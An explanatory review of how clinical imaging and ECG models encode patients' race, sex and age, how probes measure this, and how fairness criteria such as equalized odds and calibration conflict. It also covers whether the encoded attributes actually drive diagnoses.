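# Removing race, sex and age from clinical AI models, and what fairness audits can show

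## What does it mean for a clinical model to encode race, sex or age?

Clinical AI models use data that a hospital already holds to estimate, for example, whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, whether a mole is malignant, or how likely a patient is to need intensive care. Developers train these models on large collections of past cases, which contain information about much more than disease. Bodies differ between men and women, and change with age, in ways that show on a scan. Neural networks, the type of program behind most such models, can even recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that radiologists cannot do this, or at least have no training in it. Race, sex and age are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts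 unequal treatment based on them. Race here means self-reported race.

A model that can infer a patient's race might treat races differently, so many researchers have tried to remove that information. Whether this is possible, and whether it would help patients, depends on what "encode", "use", "forget" and "fair" mean, and people often use these words loosely.

### From scan to embedding to prediction

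A network that reads scans has two parts, a backbone and a prediction layer. The backbone passes the image through many layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The network's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called the embedding, or representation. The prediction layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease. In the main network that Glocker and colleagues studied, the embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the outputs for 14 different conditions are all computed from it. Models that read records or clinical notes have a different kind of backbone but the same two-part structure.

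The 1,024 numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can look up where the patient's sex is encoded. Researchers instead train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the attribute from the embedding. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical method in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it to prevent further changes, and ran patients' scans through it to collect the embeddings. They then trained a logistic regression (a standard method that weighs and adds its inputs) to predict each patient's demographic group from the embeddings, and tested it on patients left out of its training.

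The score is usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a probe that predicts sex, this is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. The AUROC is also used for diagnosis, where it compares the scores of ill and healthy patients.

A model encodes an attribute if a probe can predict the attribute from its embeddings better than chance on a given dataset. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and points out that encoding therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. For example, an embedding might contain a perfect diagnosis and nothing else, in a dataset where 300 of 1,000 patients in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B are ill. A probe could still beat chance by guessing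 that ill patients come from group A. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, only the group A patient is ill in 27% of pairs and only the group B patient in 7%. In the other 66%, both have the same diagnosis and the probe can only guess. The AUROC is 0.27 plus half of 0.66, or 0.60. If both groups had equally many ill patients, the same embedding would give an AUROC of 0.50.

Results also depend on the type of probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, distinguishes linear probes, which can only weigh and add their inputs, from nonlinear ones, which can find more complicated patterns. If a linear probe does no better than guessing, a nonlinear one might still succeed. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews experiments on language models in which researchers gave probes randomised labels. Nonlinear probes tended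 to do well even on these, by memorising them, so a high score may partly reflect the probe rather than the network. Memorising should help less when the probe is tested on new patients. Belinkov also reports that probes extract a fair amount of information from networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network, which Glocker and colleagues included in their tests, is therefore a better baseline than the chance score of 0.5.

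### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

An X-ray model receives pixels, so it has no race field to delete. Even when a model does have such a field, deleting it achieves little. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of "redundant encodings", meaning that other features predict the missing one. For example, a record without a sex field may still list a pregnancy test. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make a similar point using a mathematical model in which the scoring rule uses a person's features but not their group. They note that the rule can still be biased between groups.

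The quantity a model learns to predict can also introduce bias. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used to select patients for a care management programme was less likely to choose Black patients than White patients, even when the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm treated past use of health care as a measure of need. Black patients had used less care, largely because they faced barriers in getting it, as *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* explains. Correcting the fault would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other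 places, although the mechanism does not depend on the place. A probe for race would have been the wrong tool because the fault lay in using cost as a proxy for need.

### Encoding, use and harm

Concluding that a model discriminates because a probe can find race in its embedding requires two further claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the attribute, meaning that its predictions depend on it. The prediction layer has its own weights, which may make no use of whatever in the embedding reveals a patient's sex. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with blue and orange crosses and circles, placed on a page so that colour depends on one combination of the two coordinates and shape on another. A network that learns to sort by colour needs both coordinates, so a probe could sort the shapes perfectly from the same two numbers, although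 shape has no bearing on colour. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result rules out use, but a positive result does not confirm it. Weak probes can miss information, however, so a negative result from one is less conclusive than the comparison suggests. Belinkov describes a language experiment with a similar result. Researchers trained a network on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the network.

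*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured encoding and use on the same embeddings. Probes recovered sex with an average AUROC of 0.942. The researchers then subtracted everything in the embeddings that a linear formula could predict from sex and retrained the classifiers that detect disease. The classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average. This is good evidence against linear use of sex in these models, but weaker evidence against other kinds of use, because a nonlinear probe could still recover sex after the subtraction.

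The other claim is that using this information harms patients. Some uses are medically sensible. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer, where a model that ignored sex would be worse. The worrying case is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no clinical basis, or none that holds elsewhere. A model that uses race as a shortcut may classify ill patients as healthy more often in one group than in another, and some of those patients will get treatment late.

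Groups can also fare differently when the model makes little use of the attribute. Kim and colleagues compared how well the models detected disease in four racial categories and found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best-served and worst-served categories. Subtracting race from the embeddings lowered overall AUROC by only 0.0015 and left that gap almost unchanged. Equal error rates also do not guarantee equal health. Yang and colleagues warn that a fair model may not lead to equitable outcomes. For example, a patient who is correctly flagged may still be unable to get an appointment.

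### What "forgetting" means

Removing race from a model means changing its embeddings so that a probe can predict race from them no better than chance, or no better than the diagnosis alone allows (0.60 in the example above). Developers can attempt this during training or by applying a fixed transformation to the embeddings afterwards.

Machine unlearning is a different process, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define as updating a trained model until it is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained afresh without the records chosen for deletion. The usual reason for doing this is that people want to withdraw their data, and *Machine Unlearning* (2019) opens with this case. Nahass and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images*, also propose it for maintaining clinical models, for example when an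 imaging device goes out of service.

If a hospital unlearned one woman's X-rays in this sense, the model would distinguish women from men as well as before, because it also learned the distinction from thousands of other scans. If the hospital instead erased sex from the embeddings, her scans would still influence everything else in the model. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (2022) presents the removal of attributes from embeddings as a new kind of machine unlearning. Yoon and colleagues, who write about language models, want to reserve the term for deleting specified records, because different goals need different tests. Their reason also applies to clinical models. Deletion can be tested by comparing the model with one retrained without the deleted records. The removal of sex can't be tested this way, because every patient's record carries the attribute and no records would be left for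 retraining.

### Three measures of fairness

To find out whether a model treats groups unequally, an auditor has to decide what should be equal. The three main answers in the literature are statistical conditions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a score can meet a statistical condition and still harm groups unequally, depending on how people use it.

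A hypothetical classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both group A, which has 300 ill patients, and group B, which has 100. It assigns every flagged patient a 67% risk of disease and everyone else a 5% risk. These risks are correct for the two groups combined, since 320 of the 480 flagged patients are ill, as are 80 of the 1,520 others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
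| Ill patients, out of 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 31% | 17% |
| False-negative rate (ill patients missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (healthy patients flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 77% | 47% |
| Share of other patients who are ill | 8.7% | 2.4% |

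**Demographic parity** requires the model to flag the same share of patients in each group. The classifier fails because it flags 31% of one group and 17% of the other. Hardt and colleagues criticize this criterion. A perfect classifier would also fail, because it would flag 300 patients in group A and 100 in group B. A classifier could pass by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong patients in the other, as long as it flagged the same share of each group.

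**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in its place, requires false-negative and false-positive rates to be equal across groups. Group membership may then affect the prediction only through the true diagnosis. The classifier meets this requirement and has no underdiagnosis gap, the difference between groups in how often ill patients are called healthy.

**Calibration by group** requires the stated risks to be correct within each group. Of the patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the disease in both group A and group B. The classifier also fails this test, because its 67% risk for flagged patients is too low in group A, where 77% of them are ill, and too high in group B, where 47% are. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that scores like these give a decision-maker a reason to interpret the same number differently depending on the patient's group.

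Better engineering would not fix this, because the conflict comes from the difference in prevalence, the share of each group that is ill. With equal error rates, the flagged share is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 in group A and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 in group B, and the two could match only if the model flagged ill and healthy patients equally often, which would make it useless. Chouldechova, writing about scores that predict reoffending, gives a formula that covers the meaning of a flag. Write p for prevalence, PPV for the share of flagged patients who are ill, and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then

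FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is 3/7 in group A and 1/9 in group B. If a flagged patient is equally likely to be ill in either group, and the model misses the same share of ill patients in each, then healthy people in group A get false alarms almost four times as often as those in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version of this for risk scores. A score that is calibrated within each group can have the same average in both groups for ill patients, and the same average in both for healthy ones, only when prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

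Scores can be calibrated in both groups and still give equal error rates at a single cut-off. Suppose the classifier assigns its flagged patients a risk of 77% in group A and 47% in group B, and assigns the others 8.7% and 2.4%. These scores are calibrated in both groups, and a cut-off at 40% flags the same people as before, so the error rates stay equal. Parikh and colleagues mention this possibility. However, the equality depends on the cut-off. A hospital that moved it to 60% would flag nobody in group B and miss all 100 of that group's ill patients. The model must also give different scores to patients who look alike apart from their group, which it can do only if it receives the group as an input or infers it from the data.

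## How well can models recover these attributes, and from what signals?

Neural networks can often infer these attributes easily. Before 2022, researchers had shown that networks could predict age and sex from chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks could also predict race in all nine collections of scans studied, although radiologists had widely believed that scans do not reveal it.

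### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks solely to predict self-reported race, so their results measure how much information about race the images contain. A probe measures only how much of that information a network's embeddings retain.

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford; and a private set from Emory University in Atlanta. Together they hold about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded differently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans.

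The networks reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same dataset and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from a different dataset. A network that relied on a quirk of one hospital, such as a marker in the corner of the image, would have done much worse elsewhere.

The other scans came from smaller collections, and the networks only had to distinguish Black patients from White patients. A network trained on chest CT scans from a lung-screening trial scored 0.96 on new patients from the trial, 0.87 on patients at Emory and 0.90 on patients at Stanford. Networks scored 0.81 on mammograms and about 0.92 on neck X-rays. For hand X-rays the paper reports both 0.91 and 0.87, and neither figure is precise because the collection has only 691 images. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues scored only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from another hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the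 score was lower because of how Jabbour's team adapted its network to the new data, but they could not check without access to the images.

### Explanations that failed

The networks do not seem to identify race through another recorded characteristic that differs between racial groups, such as body build. If they did, that characteristic should predict race nearly as well as the image does, but when Gichoya and colleagues trained simple models on the recorded characteristics alone, none came close.

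| Information given to the model | Patients | AUROC without the image | AUROC with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 at most | 0.97 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 at most | 0.97 to 0.99 |

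They also held some of these characteristics roughly constant. The image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Separating the patients by age or sex made no appreciable difference either.

Bone density was another possible signal, because earlier studies had found it to be higher on average in Black patients than in White patients, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers cut off the brightest part of the range so that bone no longer stood out. Networks still identified Black patients with AUROCs of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. Average brightness alone did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible, so this test is weaker than the others.

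However, a network trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR in which disease was equally distributed predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.75. The drop may come from a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding patients, but it may also mean that disease contributes more to race prediction than the labels suggest.

A more general weakness is that a recorded characteristic is a crude summary of what an image shows. Body-mass index is one number, while an X-ray shows where on the body the fat lies. Many weak cues can also add up to an accurate prediction. Suppose that each cue alone gives an AUROC of 0.61, the best the disease labels achieved, and that the cues are independent and normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. The AUROC from *n* cues together is then Φ(0.28√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so about 45 cues would give 0.97.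 Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of features might be partly responsible, although they could not identify any that explained the performance.

### Where in the image is the signal?

To locate the signal, the researchers filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad, gradual changes in brightness, and a high-pass filter keeps fine detail such as edges and texture. Networks recognised race from either kind of filtered image. Low-pass filtering reduced performance substantially only once the image was badly blurred. Performance stayed high under high-pass filtering even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

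Shrinking the images worked no better. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels or more, and was better than chance even at 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The team then divided each X-ray into a grid of nine patches. Removing any one patch made little difference to how well networks predicted race. Most single patches were enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, although some held little information. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from the image with the lungs removed. They did better with the lungs removed, but still not as well as with the full image. When the team covered the areas that seemed to matter most to a network's prediction, the AUROC fell but remained at 0.67 or above.

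Results for heart MRI were different. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 218 Black and 218 White participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research study. The two groups were matched by age and sex, and everyone was scanned at one site. A network identified race correctly in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when they instead blurred the heart and kept the rest.

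Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network were consistent with this. The strongest area was the heart in only 6% of test images, another part of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and an imaging artefact in 50%. Some of the artefacts also come from body fat, since one common type consists of faint repeated copies of the skin and fat layers. The Black participants had a somewhat higher average body-mass index (28.6 against 26.9), so body fat is a plausible cue here, even though body-mass index alone barely predicted race in CheXpert.

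The heart itself may still carry some information. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on hand-drawn outlines of the heart alone, and it was right 74% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 55% for cropped images, which also include the heart's shape. Perhaps the outlines helped because they showed where the heart sat in the frame, which cropping hides.

### Confounders and machine settings

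Models recover race much less well from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos from almost 100,000 Stanford patients and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex and between 0.63 and 0.71 for race, and estimates of age were off by about nine years on average. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart did worse on race, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60.

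Duffy and colleagues then linked race to sex in the training data. In one training set, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The stronger the link, the better the network appeared to recognise race, until it did about as well as networks do at recognising sex. The researchers did the same with age, and across these experiments the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Linking sex or age to race in the same way barely changed how well networks predicted sex or age. A network that has learned to label men as White would succeed only among patients whose sex and race are linked in that way.

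This shows that a confounder, a characteristic that differs between the groups, can produce apparent race recognition, though how much it does so in ordinary data is less clear. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, and matching the groups by sex lowered the AUROC for White race only from 0.59 to 0.57. Differences in disease may explain more. Chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of the records for Black patients and 25% of those for White patients. A model given only patients' other diagnoses distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the networks given the ultrasound videos. Known confounders might therefore account for most of the signal in ultrasound. In chest X-rays, they yield an AUROC of only 0.65, compared with 0.97 for models given the images.

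Some of that gap may come from how hospitals take and process the images. Gichoya and colleagues looked for this, but networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still recognised race. They presumed that staff at the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged everyone in the same way. Lotter (2024) gives reason to doubt that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Using two public chest X-ray datasets, Lotter found that technical factors, such as the view from which an X-ray is taken, influenced networks' predictions of race, partly reflecting differences between racial groups in the datasets.

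Lotter then calibrated a disease-detection model to account for the technical differences, and the underdiagnosis gap shrank. The calibration did not use patients' race or require removing race from the model. The result does not show that technical factors explain the whole signal, and Lotter expects many others to contribute.

### Retinas, tissue slides and heart rhythms

Models can also predict sex from images outside radiology. *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.82 for predicting sex from embeddings of retinal photographs. The researchers could also use the embeddings to trace 40% of the photographs to a particular patient, and the higher AUROC is for those photographs.

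Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces on pathology slides. Since hospitals also serve different populations, a model that can identify the hospital from these traces can better predict the patient's race. Howard and colleagues inferred patients' ethnicity from such traces in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias* (2021). *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes linear probes that identified both the source hospital and the patient far better than chance from embeddings of 6,756 slides. The hospital was no harder to identify from the embeddings of the newer of the two networks tested.

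Models can predict sex and estimate age from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network on recordings from about 500,000 patients. On 275,000 other patients, it predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and age with an average error of about seven years.

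### What foundation models encode

Hospitals are more likely to use a foundation model than to train a network to recognise race, which they have little reason to do. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. A hospital can leave the model unchanged and train only a small prediction layer on its embeddings. Any prediction layer built this way can use whatever information the embeddings encode.

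Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, applied linear probes to three of these models, using 15,000 CheXpert patients:

| Foundation model | Training images | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Figures from scientific papers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology, including CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

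The DINOv2 row is the most informative because its developers built the model for general images, not medicine, yet a linear probe could tell women's X-rays from men's almost perfectly. Ordinary visual features evidently capture much of what distinguishes the groups. Similarly, Lee and colleagues trained networks only to trace the outline of the heart in MRI scans, and a simple classifier could then recover race from the embeddings with 95% accuracy, even when the networks had been trained on participants of a single race.

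Race is harder to recover from these embeddings than from the images. In MIMIC-CXR, Kim and colleagues distinguished Black patients from White patients with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the foundation model. Gichoya and colleagues reached 0.97 with a network trained to predict race from images. The comparison is rough because a linear probe is much less powerful than a full network. Bahre et al. (2024), in *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations*, also describe the demographic signal in embeddings as reduced, and suggest that this may make diagnosis rates fairer.

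Demographic information is spread widely across the embeddings of X-ray foundation models. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) recovered age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance from the embeddings of two such models. They ranked the numbers in each embedding by their influence on the prediction, deleted the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and retrained the classifier on the rest. Deleting half lowered the AUROC for sex by less than 0.01 and hardly changed the results for the other attributes.

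The insurance result is a caution against reading biology into these findings. Insurance is not a physical trait, so the classifier must have relied on things that correlate with it in American hospitals. Age is an obvious one, because most Americans over 65 have Medicare. Race is also a social category, and a classifier could recover it in much the same way.

Researchers disagree about how embeddings encode race. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection methods on embeddings of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images. Probes found sex but missed race, while several other methods flagged both. The team concluded that race is encoded in a weaker, more diffuse or nonlinear form, and hypothesized that differences in how hospitals acquire images may be responsible.

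The 13 methods gave only weak evidence of a race signal. Three of them always reported a signal in artificial data that contained none. Only three or four of the other ten flagged race in CheXpert. Another method, which often flagged the clinical data, also gave constant false positives on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and several of the real embeddings were longer than that. Within every model, the results for age and race were identical, which suggests that the methods could not distinguish the two.

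Askari and Golnari's results are also evidence against a mainly nonlinear signal. On RAD-DINO embeddings, their linear probe for race scored 0.802 and a nonlinear one 0.804. On BiomedCLIP embeddings, the linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear one. They had data from 15,000 patients, while Cajas and colleagues used about 2,000 images. The probes in *ShortKit-ML* may have had too little data to detect race, or the threshold may have been too strict.

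Cajas and colleagues' comparison of patients with the same diagnosis is more useful. Among CheXpert patients who shared a diagnosis, such as fluid around the lungs, about as many methods flagged sex and race as in the full dataset. These counts have the same weaknesses, but they fit the earlier finding that networks recognise race in patients with no visible disease. Differences in diagnosis are therefore unlikely to fully explain how models recover sex and race.

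Generative models provide another kind of evidence. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) presents RoentGen-v2, which produces artificial chest X-rays from a text description that includes age, race and sex. A separate classifier identified the requested race in 98% of the artificial images and the requested sex in all of them. On real X-rays, the classifier was right about race 95% of the time and about sex 97% of the time. The generator had thus learned how X-rays labelled with each race tend to look, which a network can do even when nobody can describe the differences. It may also have exaggerated them.

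### Deleting the signal from the input

Cropping a heart MRI comes close to removing the signal that models use to predict race, and a model that measures the heart loses little as a result. Cropping doesn't work for chest X-rays because the signal extends across the image and across coarse and fine detail, and a single patch can be enough to predict race.

The earlier calculation helps show how hard such a signal can be to remove. If 45 independent cues gave an AUROC of 0.97, deleting half of them would still leave about 0.90, and deleting 40 would leave 0.73. The signal is even harder to remove from real images and embeddings because many of their cues repeat the same information, which is why Santos and colleagues could discard half of an embedding with almost no effect.

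Correcting cues one by one also requires knowing what they are. A hospital can standardise its X-ray views or allow for them in calibration, and Lotter's result suggests this is worth doing for its own sake. But the known cues in chest X-rays don't explain the full signal, so a developer who corrected them all would still have to test whether a model could recover race.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making imaging models "colorblind" may be impossible, and recommend checking models for racial bias and designing them to produce equal outcomes. Their experiments support a slightly narrower conclusion, because blurring, noise, filtering and masking are general-purpose ways of damaging an image and were not designed to remove race while preserving the rest. Damage severe enough to hide race would probably hide disease as well. A method that learns what to remove could in principle do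 better, but it would have to work on the patterns a network extracts from the image, because no one can identify which pixels to remove.

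## Does a model that encodes an attribute use it?

Chest X-ray models usually encode a patient's sex and age, and often race, in their embeddings. It is harder to establish whether the diagnosis depends on that information, because nobody can change a patient's race in an X-ray and leave the rest of the image alone. Researchers instead test this indirectly by comparing many models, examining how embeddings are arranged, or altering the embeddings and checking how the predictions change.

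### Stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that models use the attributes they encode. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic labels, four attributes, six training methods, 12 sets of training settings and three random starting points. The labels were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and "No Finding" (nothing wrong on the X-ray). The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The training methods included ordinary training, which minimises average error with no fairness measure, and several methods meant to make models fairer.

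For each model, the researchers used a probe to measure encoding. They also measured the underdiagnosis gap between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, or Black and White patients. The age gaps were as large as 30%. The paper gives the correlation between encoding and the gap for five of the 16 pairings of label and attribute:

| Label | Attribute | Correlation (R) |
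|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but each rests on far fewer than 3,456 models. The reported p-values imply about 24 to 34 models per correlation. That would fit the 36 models that a single training method produced for each pairing, minus those the researchers excluded for an AUROC below 0.7.

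A correlation across models also does not prove that they use the attribute. The models differed in their training settings, such as the learning rate, and a setting can affect encoding and the gap separately. For example, some settings might produce features that capture a patient's build well but miss faint signs of disease in young people. Encoding of age and the age gap would then rise together, even if no prediction layer used age. Encoding could also be stronger in models that capture the disease better, since features of a disease can reveal the group, as Parikh and colleagues note.

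Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it, yet they conclude that medical imaging AI relies on demographic shortcuts. Such reliance would produce the correlations they found, but either alternative would produce similar ones. Their experiments with removing the demographic information are better evidence because they deliberately changed the encoding.

### What a probe finds in an untrained network

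Some of what a probe finds has nothing to do with learning to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues trained probes for race on four versions of the same network and tested them on CheXpert. The AUROCs are for distinguishing each racial group from the other two:

| What the network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
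| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained without medical images as from those of a network trained on tens of thousands of X-rays. A probe's success on a disease model is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to recognise race, and even weaker evidence that it uses race.

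The team then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC was higher than that of a probe on the disease-only network, by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. The disease-only network had kept much less information about race than it could have. The joint network was no better at detecting disease, which suggests that information about race and sex did not help. But the researchers point out that the same result could occur if the disease-only network was already inferring race, because supplying race during training would then add nothing.

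### How much of the gap comes from the test patients?

Racial groups in a test set also differ in other ways. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and fewer of them had an effusion. To see how much these differences explained the gaps, Glocker and colleagues redrew the test sets so that each racial group had the same number of X-rays, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.

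On the original CheXpert test set, the model gave the label "No Finding" to 23% of Black patients who had a finding and 20% of White patients who had one. On the redrawn test set, both rates were 20%. On MIMIC-CXR, redrawing changed the rates from 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients to 21% and 20%. The gap in detecting effusion on CheXpert stayed at six percentage points. The model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients on the original set, and 72% and 78% on the redrawn set.

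Swapping the models between hospitals supported the same conclusion. A model trained in Boston showed nearly the same gaps on the Stanford patients as the model trained at Stanford, although the two were trained on quite different data.

Resampling a test set can show that differences in age or prevalence produced a gap, but not that the model ignores the attribute. For example, if a model used age, matching the racial groups by age would hide the resulting gap between them without changing the model. The effusion gap also has several possible causes besides the model's use of race, including label errors.

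### Comparing directions in the embedding

The prediction layer is simple enough to examine directly. It computes a score

s = w · z + b,

where z is the embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The average scores of two groups therefore differ by w · (m₁ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' average embeddings. If the line between the two averages is at right angles to w, the difference is zero, however easily a probe can tell the groups apart.

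Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that measures fluid and one that is always 2 higher in men than in women. A probe could identify sex perfectly from the second number, whether or not the model uses that number in its score. If the model gives the two numbers weights of 3 and 0, sex has no effect on the score. If the weights are 3 and 0.5, every man scores 1 point higher than a woman with the same amount of fluid, which on the usual log-odds scale turns a 20% risk into a 40% risk.

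Glocker and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the disease-only network, patients with and without disease separated along the first direction. Men and women did not differ detectably along it, and of the three pairs of racial groups, only Asian and Black patients did. In the joint network, patients differed mainly by sex along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. The informative result is that disease and race fell along different directions, since the method always produces directions at right angles.

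This is evidence against heavy use of race or sex, but the researchers examined only four directions in an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a prediction layer can put a large weight on a direction along which patients barely vary. Black patients' final scores for effusion differed from those of the other two groups even on the redrawn test set, which gives some reason to suspect that the model used race. The difference doesn't prove it, because effusions might be smaller or less advanced in one group. The team found no strong evidence that the model used race, but said it could have missed weak effects.

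### Subtracting the attribute

When Kim and colleagues subtracted sex or race from embeddings and retrained the disease classifiers, AUROC hardly fell. They ran the same test on age, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses from the patients' records, for ten findings and six foundation models.

Heart failure mattered most, with a drop of 0.018, although probes recovered it less well (AUROC 0.774) than sex or race. Age was also near the top, at 0.012. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in these drops. The strength of encoding added less than 1%. Classifiers apparently used the attributes that helped them predict the label, which were often not the easiest to read from the embedding.

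The subtraction removes only linear information, so the team repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear method. The order of the attributes stayed the same, and the drops for sex and race were about a fifth of the drop for heart failure.

Two other weaknesses are harder to answer. First, the researchers retrained the classifier after each subtraction, so they measured whether it needed the attribute rather than whether it had used it. A classifier that had used race could switch to another cue during retraining and do just as well. Second, AUROC can miss this kind of use. In the example with men's scores raised by 1 point, the ranking of patients within each sex stays the same, so overall AUROC may barely change, even though the share of ill patients below a fixed cut-off does.

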